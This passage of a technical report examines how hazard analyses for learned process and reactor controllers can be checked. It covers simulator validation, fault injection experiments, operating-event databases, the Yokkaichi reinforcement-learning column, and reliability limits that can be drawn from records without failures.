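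DARE did well in a test with a faulty sensor, in which Shorthill and colleagues made the sodium temperature reading drift upwards by 0.1 °C per second during a transient. It rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, but also 376 of the 691 correct ones. However, DARE would give a high score to a faulty reading that resembles an ordinary one. If the buffer tank's gauge jams at mid-scale and a surge arrives, the mid-scale level and high inflow look just like the first moments of any surge. DARE treats each moment separately, so it can't detect that the level reading has failed to rise for a minute and a half.

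A more basic limitation is that GOTHIC supplied both the training data and the "true" temperatures in all these tests. DARE measures how close a prediction is to what the simulator has produced before. If the simulator is wrong about the reactor in some well-covered region, the network will learn the error and DARE will still rate its predictions there as fully reliable.

### One model for training, testing and analysis

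Suppose a surge brings 8 cubic metres a minute into the buffer tank, and the outlet valve, in its usual position, lets out 5. The tank has 6 cubic metres to spare, so it fills in two minutes unless someone opens the valve further. The simulator assumes that the valve passes 9 cubic metres a minute when wide open, as the manufacturer's data sheet states, but years of deposits have narrowed the plant's valve and it passes only 7. With the valve wide open during the surge, the level would therefore fall in the simulator but keep rising in the plant.

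| | Simulator | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through the valve when wide open (m³/min) | 9 | 7 |
| Change in volume once the valve is open (m³/min) | −1 | +1 |
| Latest safe opening in a five-minute surge | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

A controller trained on this simulator can learn that opening the valve after 90 seconds does no harm. The testers run the controller through the surge on the same simulator, and the tank doesn't overflow. The analysts also take their two-minute limit for "opened too late" from the simulator, and the controller meets it. The training, the trial and the hazard analysis agree, but they all depend on one data sheet, and none of them reveals that the tank in the plant overflows three minutes into the surge.

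NAMAC has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its discrepancy checker is supposed to catch differences between forecast and reality, but one of the quantities it compares is peak fuel temperature, which sensors can't measure directly. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the checker instead compares the prognosis twin's forecast with the diagnosis twin's estimate, which it treats as the actual value. Both twins learned from GOTHIC. If GOTHIC puts the fuel 20 °C too low in some condition, both twins will probably do so too, and the checker will find no discrepancy. Comparisons of quantities that sensors do measure don't have this problem, so they deserve more weight.

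A proof about the model also depends on the data sheet, because it would use the same modelled valve. Engineers can reduce this dependence by using a second model, checking the first model against plant records they didn't use to build it, or limiting where they trust it.

### A second model

Engineers can train the controller on one model and test it on another. This should expose a policy that succeeds only because of the first model's mistakes. In the example of the n policies, suppose the second model's errors are of the same size as the first's and have a correlation of ρ with them. On average, the second model then overrates the chosen policy by only

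$$\rho \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1,\dots,e_n)\right]$$

The second model gives a fair score if its errors are unrelated to the first model's (ρ = 0), but it is no better than the first if ρ = 1. If two teams write different programs but both copy the valve's flow from the data sheet, ρ is close to 1 for the one error that matters here. The teams need separate sources of data more than separate software.

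If the models disagree, somebody has to find out which is right. One simulator owner asked NRC staff about a new model that responded differently from the old one in accidents for which there was no plant data. The staff answered that either model could be at fault, and that the owner would need a detailed engineering analysis to settle it. If the old model turned out to be wrong, the owner would also have to find out how far it had mistrained the operators, and retrain them if necessary. The same reasoning applies to a controller that learned all its behavior from the simulator, and to any time limit that analysts took from the simulator.

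Disagreement is useful even before anyone resolves it, as with the pendulum controller, where the tools' conflicting verdicts exposed an assumption about timing.

### Plant records held back for comparison

Measurements from the plant are the only evidence here that doesn't come from a model. Engineers set aside records of some past transients, tune the simulator without them, and then check whether it reproduces them. Records used for tuning can't be used for this check, because tuning can make the simulator match them even if its physics is wrong. The comparison should also cover the size and timing of changes, since the tank example depends on the difference between 30 seconds and two minutes.

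The records also have to cover the conditions a learned controller may create, because it may not act as the operators did. Suppose the tank's operators have dealt with 20 surges and never opened the valve beyond 60 per cent. The simulator could match all 20 perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when the controller opens the valve fully.

For severe accidents there may be no records. Lin and colleagues expect NAMAC to need simulated data throughout a plant's life, because a plant will never go through most of the transients it has to be ready for, and because simulations supply quantities that sensors can't. That seems right, so this remedy works best for ordinary upsets.

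Plants can also create new records through a trial phase like the one at Yokkaichi, in which operators enter the controller's suggestions by hand. Engineers can then compare the simulator's forecasts with the real plant's response to the controller's choices, while operators can still refuse a bad suggestion.

### Stated limits of validity

A simulator's owner can also record the range in which it has been compared with the plant, so that testers can set aside any run that leaves that range. The training-simulator standard has a clause on "limits of simulation". Wang and colleagues draw on a general scheme, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which grades a model from 0 to 3 on six aspects, including how faithful its physics is and how well its developers have validated it. A model needs higher grades for uses where an error would do more harm. By that reasoning, a simulator can be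 good enough to train operators but not to set a two-minute limit in a hazard analysis.

DARE's formula could help set such limits if the reference points were plant measurements instead of simulated data. The score would measure how close a simulated state is to an observed one. This would work for levels, flows and sodium temperatures, but not for the centre of the fuel, where there are no measurements to compare. Shorthill and colleagues suggest using the interpolation length in a related way, as the largest gap to leave between training cases.

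For the tank, a run with the valve wide open would score close to zero, because the plant's records only cover openings up to 60 per cent. The testers would then know not to count it as a pass. Many of the runs needed for a hazard analysis will also score low, since they are deliberately extreme. A low score means that nobody has checked the simulator under those conditions, not that it is wrong. The operators could easily check this one by opening the valve wide for a minute on a quiet day and measuring the flow.

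## Fault injection into control systems

A simulator can match a healthy plant perfectly and still not show what happens when something breaks. In fault injection, testers deliberately put a known fault into a controller, its sensors or its connections and record the consequences. Safety systems need this because much of their software does little until a fault occurs. Elks, George and colleagues (2012), in *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems*, tested two commercial reactor protection systems at the University of Virginia for the NRC. Code for handling faults made up as much as 40 to 50 per cent of the system software.

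### The parts of an experiment

Testers first choose a fault model, a simplified description of something that can go wrong. A common one is the bit flip, which changes one binary digit in memory and can represent the effect of a power surge or a cosmic ray. They then choose where and when the fault enters and how long it lasts. They also need a workload, the inputs the system is processing at the time, because a fault has no effect if the system never uses the affected value. Finally, they decide what to measure.

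For the buffer tank, the fault could be a level reading that freezes at mid-scale a minute before a surge and stays frozen for the rest of the run. The surge is the workload, and the testers measure the valve position and the true level.

Many faults are harmless. *Experimental Approach to Evaluate the Reliability of Digital I&C Systems* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2014) gives the example of a variable that should trip the reactor when it is above 10 and currently stands at 16, or 10000 in binary. If a fault changes it to 11000, or 24, the reactor still trips because 24 is also above 10. But a fault in the first digit changes it to 0, which prevents the trip.

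### Coverage depends on the faults chosen

Fault coverage is the share of injected faults that the system detects or tolerates:

$$C = \frac{\text{faults detected or tolerated}}{\text{faults injected}}$$

Lee, Kim and Jung injected 55,752 memory faults into one processor of a Korean reactor protection system with conventional software. About 91 per cent had no effect on the output. The other 5,144 would have prevented a trip, and the system's checks detected all but 116 of them. Lee and colleagues put the coverage at 97.74 per cent because they counted only the harmful faults. The formula above also counts the harmless ones and gives 99.8 per cent. Adding more harmless faults to the test would raise the second figure without making the system safer.

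The mix of fault types matters even more. If a share w_i of the faults is of type i, and the system handles a share C_i of that type, the overall coverage is

$$C = \sum_i w_i C_i$$

Suppose the tank's control computer handles 99.9 per cent of memory faults but only 20 per cent of gauge faults. A test with 99 memory faults for every gauge fault gives coverage of 99.1 per cent. If half the faults in the plant are gauge faults, coverage there is 60 per cent.

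Risk analysts use coverage to calculate failure probabilities, so these choices affect their results. In an example from Lee and colleagues, raising coverage from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the probability of an undetected failure from one in a million to one in ten million. Testing every fault is rarely possible. Lee and colleagues estimated that the processor's operating system alone would need about 8 million one-minute runs, or 15 years of testing.

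### The University of Virginia experiments

The Virginia team built scaled-down reactor protection systems from the two vendors' equipment. The software was conventional. The NRC volume on the method explains that engineers assembled it from standard function blocks and that it monitored readings such as coolant flow to determine when to trip the reactor.

In the main experiments, the team simulated a loss-of-coolant accident, injected a fault into one channel, and watched the first system for 12 seconds or the second for 30. Most of the faults were brief flips of one or more bits, but some were permanent and others corrupted messages between processors. According to the NRC summary volume, the team injected more than 20,000 faults, including more than 10,000 into the second system.

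| System and target | Faults injected | No response | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, processor registers | 5,743 | 1,730 | 4,013 |
| First, memory | 6,744 | 2,597 | 4,147 |
| Second, protection functions | 6,505 | 346 | 6,159 |
| Second, operating system | 2,378 | 319 | 2,059 |

(The published table for the first system's registers lists all 5,743 faults as detected, but that total includes the 1,730 that produced no response.)

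None of these faults stopped the systems from tripping the reactor, and the team found none that the systems mishandled. The team excluded faults with no response from its coverage estimate, which left 6,159 successes in 6,159 trials for the second system's protection functions. The formula used earlier for EPRI's blind tests gives a lower limit on coverage of 0.05^(1/6159), or 99.95 per cent. If all 346 excluded faults were failures, coverage would be 94.7 per cent.

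The true figure is probably much closer to the upper one, since a program often overwrites a corrupted value before using it. But a fault can also be silent because the system hasn't detected it yet. Of the memory faults that the first system detected, 88 per cent were detected within 1.6 seconds, and most of the rest took about ten seconds. The team stopped watching after 12 seconds, so they may have missed some slow detections. The NRC volume on that system recommends repeating each silent fault with five times the observation time, then five times that, up to about 30 minutes. Testers should treat any fault that is still silent after that as potentially dangerous.

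On the second system, after 29 of the injected faults, a processor would not restart until someone removed and reinserted its board. The NRC volume on this system attributes most of these cases to the system's own diagnostics, which count faults and block a restart after too many. An analysis that considers only broken parts could easily miss this, because the diagnostics were working as designed. On the first system, the team corrupted two messages for longer than a full control cycle, and neither produced an error report.

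The test equipment caused some of the difficulties. On the first system, the tool had to halt the processor to change a bit. When the team tried to time the faults precisely, the injection often took so long that it triggered the watchdog, a timer that reacts when a processor stops responding. Those runs showed the effects of the tool rather than the fault, so the team built a much faster injector for the second system. The error logs were also unreliable. One log recorded eight seconds between the first detection and the system's switch to two processors, but direct measurements of the delay from fault to switch were mostly between 30 and 50 milliseconds.

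The team also forgot to record whether the first system had disconnected its outputs during the ten-second delays. By the time they noticed, the equipment had been taken apart for another organisation. They could not use some injection methods because of trade secrets, and they advise independent testers to reserve a quarter of a project's effort for working with the vendor.

Elks and colleagues warn against reading the results as a rating of the two products, because a real protection system has more redundancy. The results are good evidence that the method works on conventional equipment, and that hundreds of faults can remain unexplained after a few seconds of observation.

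### Faults in a learned controller

A learned controller also runs on processors and memory, so experiments like these can test that hardware, but they don't test how the network responds to a wrong sensor reading that looks plausible.

The second Virginia system had three processors that compared their data, so a flipped bit in one of them showed up as a disagreement. Suppose the buffer tank has three processors running identical copies of the trained network, all reading the same level gauge. If the gauge freezes at mid-scale, all three output the same wrong valve position. No error flag appears, because the processors agree and the reading is within its normal range. The same reading can also make a conventional controller set the valve wrongly, but with a network somebody has to inject the fault to see the effect.

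Drift is harder to catch because it can take weeks to matter. Suppose the controller has learned to open the valve wide when the gauge reads "high", which normally leaves 6 cubic metres of space. A surge adds 3 cubic metres a minute, so each cubic metre that the gauge under-reads shortens the two-minute margin by 20 seconds. If the error grows by 0.1 cubic metres a day, the margin is gone after 60 days. A 30-second test of a drifting gauge would not reveal this problem. Testers should start the run with the accumulated error, then begin the surge, and repeat the test with several sizes of error, including small ones.

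Faults in the network's weights, the fitted numbers that determine its behaviour, vary widely in their effects. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping its last bit changes it by 0.00000006, which is unlikely to matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably push the output to an extreme that a range check can catch. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and the controller may behave normally in most conditions but move the valve the wrong way in a few.

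A checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights, would reveal any of these flips if the computer recalculated it regularly. It can't reveal weights that faulty training data made wrong from the start. To test for that, engineers have to put the fault into the data, for example by making every level reading ten per cent low, then train a second controller and compare the two. Each fault requires a full training run, so they can test only a few.

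The link to the plant can fail too. If a message from the gauge is lost and the software repeats the last reading, the network receives the same input as it would from a frozen gauge. If a command to the valve is lost, the valve stays where it was, but the controller acts as if the valve had moved.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Idaho National Laboratory tested the effects of corrupted data on a learned control system that predicted malfunctions and chose control actions for a simulated reactor. *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* compares two versions, one built with ordinary machine-learning tools and one with tools that automate much of the model building. The two were similarly resilient to corruption of the training data, the live readings and the models. This result is useful for choosing between the tools, but both versions could still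 be weak. The assessment was qualitative, so it doesn't provide a coverage figure.

These tests take more care to score than the Virginia experiments, where the correct response during the accident was to trip the reactor, because a learned controller may have several acceptable responses to a surge. Testers can run the same surge with and without the fault and compare the valve commands, but a different command isn't necessarily worse, so they have to judge the response by the level in the tank.

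### Matching the results to the hazard list

Fault injection tests a hazard analysis only if somebody compares each result with the list. The comparison should cover both the unsafe control action and its cause, since an analysis can include one and omit the other. Here are four possible results for the tank.

| Injected fault | What happens | On the hazard list? |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge frozen at mid-scale, then a surge | The valve isn't opened further and the tank overflows | Yes: scenario confirmed |
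| Level gauge frozen at "high", normal inflow | The controller closes the valve in time | Yes: scenario not triggered |
| Inflow meter stuck at "surge" | The valve opens at low level and the tank runs dry | The action is listed, but this cause is missing |
| Level readings arrive 20 seconds late | The valve swings open and shut, and the downstream unit trips | Neither the action nor the loss is listed |

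The first result shows that the scenario can happen with this controller, at least in simulation. It is a reason to check the safeguards, but it provides no evidence that the list is complete.

The second doesn't justify deleting the entry. "Further experiments needed", the Virginia team's suggested label for silent faults, would suit it too.

An effect directly reveals that the analysis is incomplete only if it matches no entry. In the third row, the analysts identified the right unsafe action but didn't consider a faulty inflow meter. The gap in the fourth row is bigger, because the analysts missed a hazard that a formal proof would not have revealed either. Testers would find it only if the simulation included the downstream unit, since this run would have passed a test that measured only the tank's level.

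Testers are unlikely to find such gaps if they take all their faults from the hazard list. The Virginia team had earlier tested a conventional digital controller for the water level in a nuclear plant's steam generator. They reviewed the controller's hazard analysis and other documents, and chose targets such as inputs, outputs and set points. They also targeted random memory locations, which gave them a chance of finding effects nobody had predicted.

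For the tank, a simple alternative is to list the signals and apply every type of fault to each one. The controller has three signals: the level reading, the inflow reading and the valve command. Each can be stuck, offset, noisy, late or lost, which makes 15 single faults and 75 pairs of faults on different signals. Varying the size and timing of the faults would add many more runs, but a simulator could run them quickly.

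Fault injection can expose the effects of a cause nobody has thought of. For example, foaming gives the controller much the same readings as a frozen gauge, so a test with a frozen gauge shows how the controller would respond to foaming. The testers would have to disable the high-level trip in the same run, because foam can also stop the trip from working.

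## What operating records show

Working plants produce some faults that nobody thought to test. Their operating records can reveal a gap in a hazard analysis if they contain enough detail to recognise one. The best records concern conventional digital control in US nuclear plants. There are far fewer records for learned controllers, and most of the public ones come from the companies that sell or use them.

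### Digital control in US nuclear plants

NRC rules require nuclear plants to submit a licensee event report after events such as failures of safety systems. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) searched the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 for digital control failures. Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho National Laboratory give the full analysis in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which the NRC published in June 2026.

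A search for ten terms, including "software", "microprocessor" and "digital feedwater control", produced 206 candidates. After reading them, the analysts kept 43 events, 23 from hardware and 20 from software. They attributed 19 of the period's about 340 unexpected reactor trips to digital control failures.

Plants reported five digital events in 2016 and eight in 2023. Digital events' share of all reports rose about fourfold, from 1.37 to 5.56 per cent, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144.

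The published percentages for causes convert to the following counts.

| Type of event | Cause | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Design, manufacture or installation | 8 |
| Hardware | Human error, maintenance or procedures | 7 |
| Hardware | Ageing, wear or another internal fault | 5 |
| Hardware | Surroundings, such as electrical noise | 1 |
| Hardware | Other | 2 |
| Software | Design and modelling errors | 9 |
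| Software | Incorrect logic | 5 |
| Software | Wrong configuration or set point | 5 |
| Software | Inadequate procedure | 1 |

Only five of the 43 events came from a component that aged, wore out or failed internally. This favours methods such as STPA, which also cover causes in working equipment. The support is indirect because the study did not check whether the plants' own hazard analyses had listed any of these causes.

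The second source was the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS), a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. It includes many events too minor to report to the NRC. The analysts started with 2,104 events from 1997 to 2023 and identified 636 as potentially related to digital control. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with 31 counted in both. More than half concerned radiation monitors or the plant process computer. Only seven were in digital turbine control, which is closer to the kind of system that might one day be learned.

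The cause is unknown for 433 of the hardware-related events (88.5 per cent) and 109 of the software-related ones (61.2 per cent). An entry such as "processor locked up" may confirm that a control action was missing, but it can't confirm or refute the analysts' explanation of why. Liu and colleagues advise against using these records to estimate how likely each cause is.

The two databases also give conflicting counts for 2023. The IRIS count fell to a record low of two events, which the NRC report suggests may reflect better designs and maintenance. But plants reported eight digital events to the NRC for that year, and IRIS is supposed to be the broader source. Unless the databases date events differently, at least six of the eight are missing from the IRIS count. They may be under another cause category, since the IRIS search used only one, "Digital/Cyber/Instrumentation Condition". Either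 way, the fall is poor evidence that digital control became safer.

Two analysts could also sort borderline events differently, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often reviewers agreed. These problems are not new. In *An Investigation of Digital Instrumentation and Control System Failure Modes* (2010), Korsah, Cetiner and colleagues found that even the most useful of the seven databases they studied did not meet their needs.

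### What a failure rate would require

A count of failures becomes a rate only when somebody divides it by the opportunities to fail:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{operating hours}}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{demands}}$$

For older, mostly analogue reactor protection equipment, the NRC has figures for both failures and the number of demands (occasions when the equipment has to act) or hours over which they occurred. Pressure sensors, for example, had about 35 failures in 43 million hours, or 0.8 per million hours.

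IRIS holds running hours and demands for pumps, valves and generators, but not for software. It also doesn't link software to an identified device, so an analyst can't tell how many copies of a program are in service. Analysts can instead use the running hours of the hardware connected to the failed digital parts, but according to the NRC report, this leaves out every component that never failed.

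A failure rate calculated only from the operating hours of controllers that failed can be far too high. Suppose 100 identical controllers each run for 8,000 hours and five of them fail once. The true rate is five failures in 800,000 hours, or 6.25 per million hours. An analyst who has hours only for the five that failed would calculate 125 per million hours, which is 20 times too high.

Operating hours may be the wrong measure anyway, because software doesn't wear out and a flaw in it does nothing until the right conditions trigger it. EPRI distinguishes such systematic failures from random ones and gives them a probability of 1 once the trigger occurs. A trained network whose weights no longer change behaves in much the same way. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate that machine-learning algorithms give the same output for the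 same input.

For the buffer tank, the useful number is therefore how many surges arrived while the level was high, not how long the controller was switched on, because a thousand hours of operation might include no such surges. Each row of the hazard table needs its own count of demands.

### Whether the databases could reveal a learned controller

The ten search terms do not include machine learning, neural networks or reinforcement learning. The search would still find a report about a learned controller if it contained "software" or "computer", but the analysts had no separate category for such reports. They would probably have classed an error in the training data as a design and modelling error. The search would miss a report stating only that operators took manual control after the level began to swing.

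The cause category in IRIS is no more specific. The NRC report also proposes a coding scheme for future events that includes software causes such as programming flaws, logic errors and wrong set points. The scheme has no code for training data, rewards or drift, although the report's overview describes neural networks as a method that logic units often use. The published figures therefore can't show whether a learned controller contributed to any of these events, or whether any of the plants had one.

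The categories for what went wrong have a similar limitation. The most common in the event reports were "fail to operate or loss of function" and "output errors". The emergency cooling pump that switched itself off would presumably fall under the first, which doesn't show that its logic did what the designers had specified.

An older NRC list is closer to STPA. It includes tasks that don't respond, or that respond too early, too late or incorrectly. But it defines "late" and "incorrect" against a specification, which a learned rule doesn't have, and it doesn't record the state of the plant. "Valve opened late" can't be matched to a row of the tank's table unless the record also gives the level and the inflow.

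### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest public record of a learned controller in a process plant comes from the butadiene column at Yokkaichi. JSR owned the plant during the first trial, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's user conference in 2026. The figures come from ENEOS Materials, which uses the controller, and Yokogawa, which sells it, sponsored the coverage.

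Operators used to adjust the column's two valves about every 15 minutes. Sakura said the operators vetted the controller's suggestions for six months before the 35-day run, which had no manual takeovers and produced nothing outside specification. Over the following year, the controller coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant officially adopted the system after that longer test.

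According to Sakura, the controller has been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. Fixed rules limit what it can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off.

This record is good evidence that a learned controller can do a useful job on a real column for years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a hazard analysis is right. The four years cover more than one version of the controller, so only part of the record applies to the current one. What counts as "problems related to the model" also depends on who judges the cause. If a valve moved oddly because a sensor had drifted, one engineer might blame the sensor and another the controller.

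The fixed limits could provide better evidence. Whenever a limit stops the controller from moving a valve too far, the controller has attempted something the engineers ruled out in advance. A count of those attempts, with the column's state each time, would show which hazards in a hazard analysis actually arise with this controller. Sakura's talk, as reported, includes no such count.

The telephone calls from operators who wanted to stop the controller during the 35-day run are another lost source of evidence. The operators left it on after asking, so the calls are consistent with a run free of takeovers. But each call came when an experienced person thought the controller might be making a mistake. With the valve positions and level readings from those minutes, analysts could check whether the controller's move was a hazard on their list, a hazard they had missed, or harmless but unfamiliar.

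When the controller works well, the column rarely reaches the very high or low levels where a wrong command would be dangerous, so the records also contain less evidence about how the controller behaves there. Plant staff told Yokogawa that it keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and they hoped to narrow this to about 2 per cent.

### Other sites

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers work together on the unit that removes acidic gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes training on a simulator, an introduction in three phases and an evaluation that was still under way. The controllers use the same algorithm as the one at Yokkaichi and rely on the plant's existing safety functions. Cook (2025) reports 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per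 cent less electricity. These are company figures for efficiency. To check a hazard analysis, an analyst would need each controller's running hours, takeovers and trips, and a record of which controller acted first when several moved at once.

The same problem affects better-known uses outside chemical plants. Google announced in 2018 that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling of several of its data centres, with operators able to take back control, and reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. Imubit, a US company, sells neural networks that adjust refinery units in closed loop. Energy savings and higher yields don't help to judge a list of hazards.

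Nuclear experience is still limited to experiments. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. The test counts as experience with a learned controller only if a trained rule chose the adjustments, since automatic control doesn't have to be learned. In July, Dexter (2026) reported in *США начали испытывать искусственный интеллект на действующем ядерном реакторе* that testing of AI had begun on an operating US reactor built in 1962. Purdue's reactor also dates from 1962, so the two articles probably concern the same reactor and shouldn't count as two installations.

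In fusion research, machine learning has already acted on a real device. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes PACMAN, software from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which its developers tested in five experiments. The hot gas in a fusion device can become unstable within thousandths of a second, too fast for an operator to step in and hide a controller's mistake. However, the hazards have little in common with those of a fission reactor or a chemical column.

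Double counting is a risk in such a small field. Bye mentions a learned controller for the level of a tank in the chemical industry, which was presented at an NRC conference in 2024 and "worked perfectly" once trained. The example resembles Yokkaichi, where a conventional controller also could not do the job. If it is the same plant, the two accounts describe a single success, and Bye's leaves out the phone calls.

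The number of installations may soon grow. Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that its main plant control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. Plants that start using these functions could record their experience properly from the first day.

### Why mistakes leave few traces

Small numbers are one part of the explanation. Another is that a process plant has several defences between a bad command and an accident, and each one that works can also leave no evidence of the controller's error. If the tank's controller fails to open the outlet valve, an operator may open it by hand, and the log then contains only a manual valve movement, which looks like routine work. If the operator doesn't notice, the high-level trip shuts the inlet, and the log contains only a trip caused by high level, with no mention of the controller.

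Maintenance staff may later find that the level gauge was reading low and recalibrate it. This corrects the cause, but the event then appears in the gauge's maintenance history, and nobody has recorded that the controller ignored a working inflow meter.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep details private. Valve movements and feed rates can reveal how a plant makes its product, and a vendor has little to gain from publishing a customer's near misses.

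The law usually requires a report only after a serious consequence. The NRC's rules are relatively broad, since plants must report reactor trips and safety system malfunctions even when nobody is hurt. But if an operator corrects a controller before anything trips, the plant often doesn't have to report it, which is why IRIS contains events that the NRC's database doesn't.

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold for reporting. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A near miss that an operator corrects does not qualify. A controller on a chemical column may not count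 as high-risk under the Act, but one that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity would.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which the duty depends, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as electricity supply and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A company therefore has to check the timetable in force for its own type of system. Under either timetable, the duty does not cover the events that would be most useful for checking a hazard analysis.

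### A record that can be matched to a hazard list

Liu and colleagues propose that each record of a digital control event should identify the date, the plant, the digital component, the plant equipment it affected, how each failed, the cause, how the failure was detected, the plant's operating mode and the evidence for the classification. This would be a large improvement on current databases. To match an event to an unsafe control action, a record also needs the context, the exact command and the controller version.

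Suppose the tank's level gauge has drifted by 0.1 cubic metres a day for 70 days and now reads 7 cubic metres too low. During a surge, an operator in the plant sees through a sight glass that the tank is filling. She opens the outlet valve by hand, and nothing spills. A useful record of this event might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and operating mode | 14 May, 10:32; steady production |
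| Controller version | Version 7, in service for 70 days |
| Training history | Simulator version 3; no drifting gauges in training |
| Readings the controller received | Level normal, inflow in surge |
| True state of the plant | Level high, inflow in surge |
| Command | Outlet valve left in its usual position |
| Timing | Still not opened 90 seconds after the true level passed the high mark |
| Intervention | Operator opened the valve; the trip did not act |
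| Result without intervention | In a simulator rerun with the trip off, the tank overflows after two minutes |
| Matching unsafe control action | "Open further" not given, with the level high and the inflow in surge |
| Matching loss scenario | None: the list has a stuck gauge but not a drifting one |
| Evidence | Valve log, sight-glass observation, gauge calibration |

The record needs separate fields for the readings and the true state because STPA defines a context by what is actually happening in the plant. If the record held only the controller's readings, this event would look like a normal level and a reasonable decision to leave the valve alone. The true state often becomes known only later, here when somebody calibrates the gauge, so the record has to stay open for corrections.

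The recorded version should identify the exact weights, for example by a checksum, because a name such as "the level controller" stays the same after each retraining. If the plant also keeps a copy of that version, engineers can replay the recorded readings through it and check whether it makes the same choice. Rerunning the tank in simulation is less certain because the result depends on the simulator's model of the valve.

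The two matching fields are the most useful part of the record for checking a hazard analysis. Here the analysts had listed the right unsafe action but missed a cause, so they should add gauge drift and look for other instruments that can drift. If foam caused a spill, both fields would be empty, and the analysts would know they need another variable. Someone who didn't write the analysis should fill in these fields, because the analysts may be inclined to stretch an existing entry to make it fit.

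Event records also need a log of ordinary operation. For each version of the controller, the log would count the running hours and the number of times the plant entered each context in the hazard table, including the times when the controller did the right thing. Without it, a reader can't tell whether five late openings occurred in six surges or in 5,000. The log would also record every takeover, with a short reason, and every command that a fixed limit cut back. A plant computer can collect most of this from readings it already stores, but the operator has to supply the reason for a takeover, preferably on the same shift.

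A team of analysts would once have needed months to read thousands of such records. Bye reports that people in the nuclear industry already use large language models to search event reports and sort the lessons in them. A model could also suggest which hazard entry fits each event, with an engineer making the decision, but it can't recover a gauge reading or controller version that nobody saved.

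## Estimating what an analysis has missed

If a plant logs every surge its controller has handled and the log contains no failures, engineers can calculate how unreliable the controller might still be. Related calculations estimate how many hazards are missing from a list, or how likely the next event is to be of a new kind.

### The limit set by a clean record

Suppose the buffer tank's controller mishandles a surge with probability p, and each surge is independent of the others. It handles n surges in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As with EPRI's blind tests, the 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

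$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a controller that runs continuously, the running time T replaces n, and the limit on the failure rate is about 3/T.

| Record without failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 20 trials, as in each condition of the drone tests | 14% per trial |
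| 840 hours, the length of the 35-day run at Yokkaichi | 0.0036 failures per hour |
| 3 million hours | 1 failure per million hours |

The second limit is one failure in 280 hours, or about 12 days. A controller that fails that often on average still has about a 5 per cent chance of running for 35 days without a failure. Supporting a target of one failure in a million hours would take 342 years of operation at a single plant, or almost three and a half years at 100 plants with identical controllers.

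Aircraft requirements are stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

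Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no other evidence, the chance that a system runs for a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 35 clean days, the odds of another 35 are even, and the chance of a clean year is about 9 per cent.

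An independent safety layer makes the target easier to reach. If the tank's high-level trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the controller can fail once in 1,000 hours and the tank will still overflow only once in a million hours. Supporting the controller's rate takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months. But the calculation assumes that the controller and the trip fail for unrelated reasons, and foam can cause both to fail.

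Simulation also shortens testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. They doubted that many real-time systems would meet these conditions, but a controller that handles surges in a tank might. At one surge a week, 3,000 surges would take more than 57 years in the plant, but a simulator could run them overnight.

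In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the rule for what counts as a pass are right. Without that assurance, a limit from 3,000 clean surges applies only to the simulated tank. Littlewood and Strigini also denied the frequent claim that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling on what testing can support. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and the budget.

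### What counts as a trial

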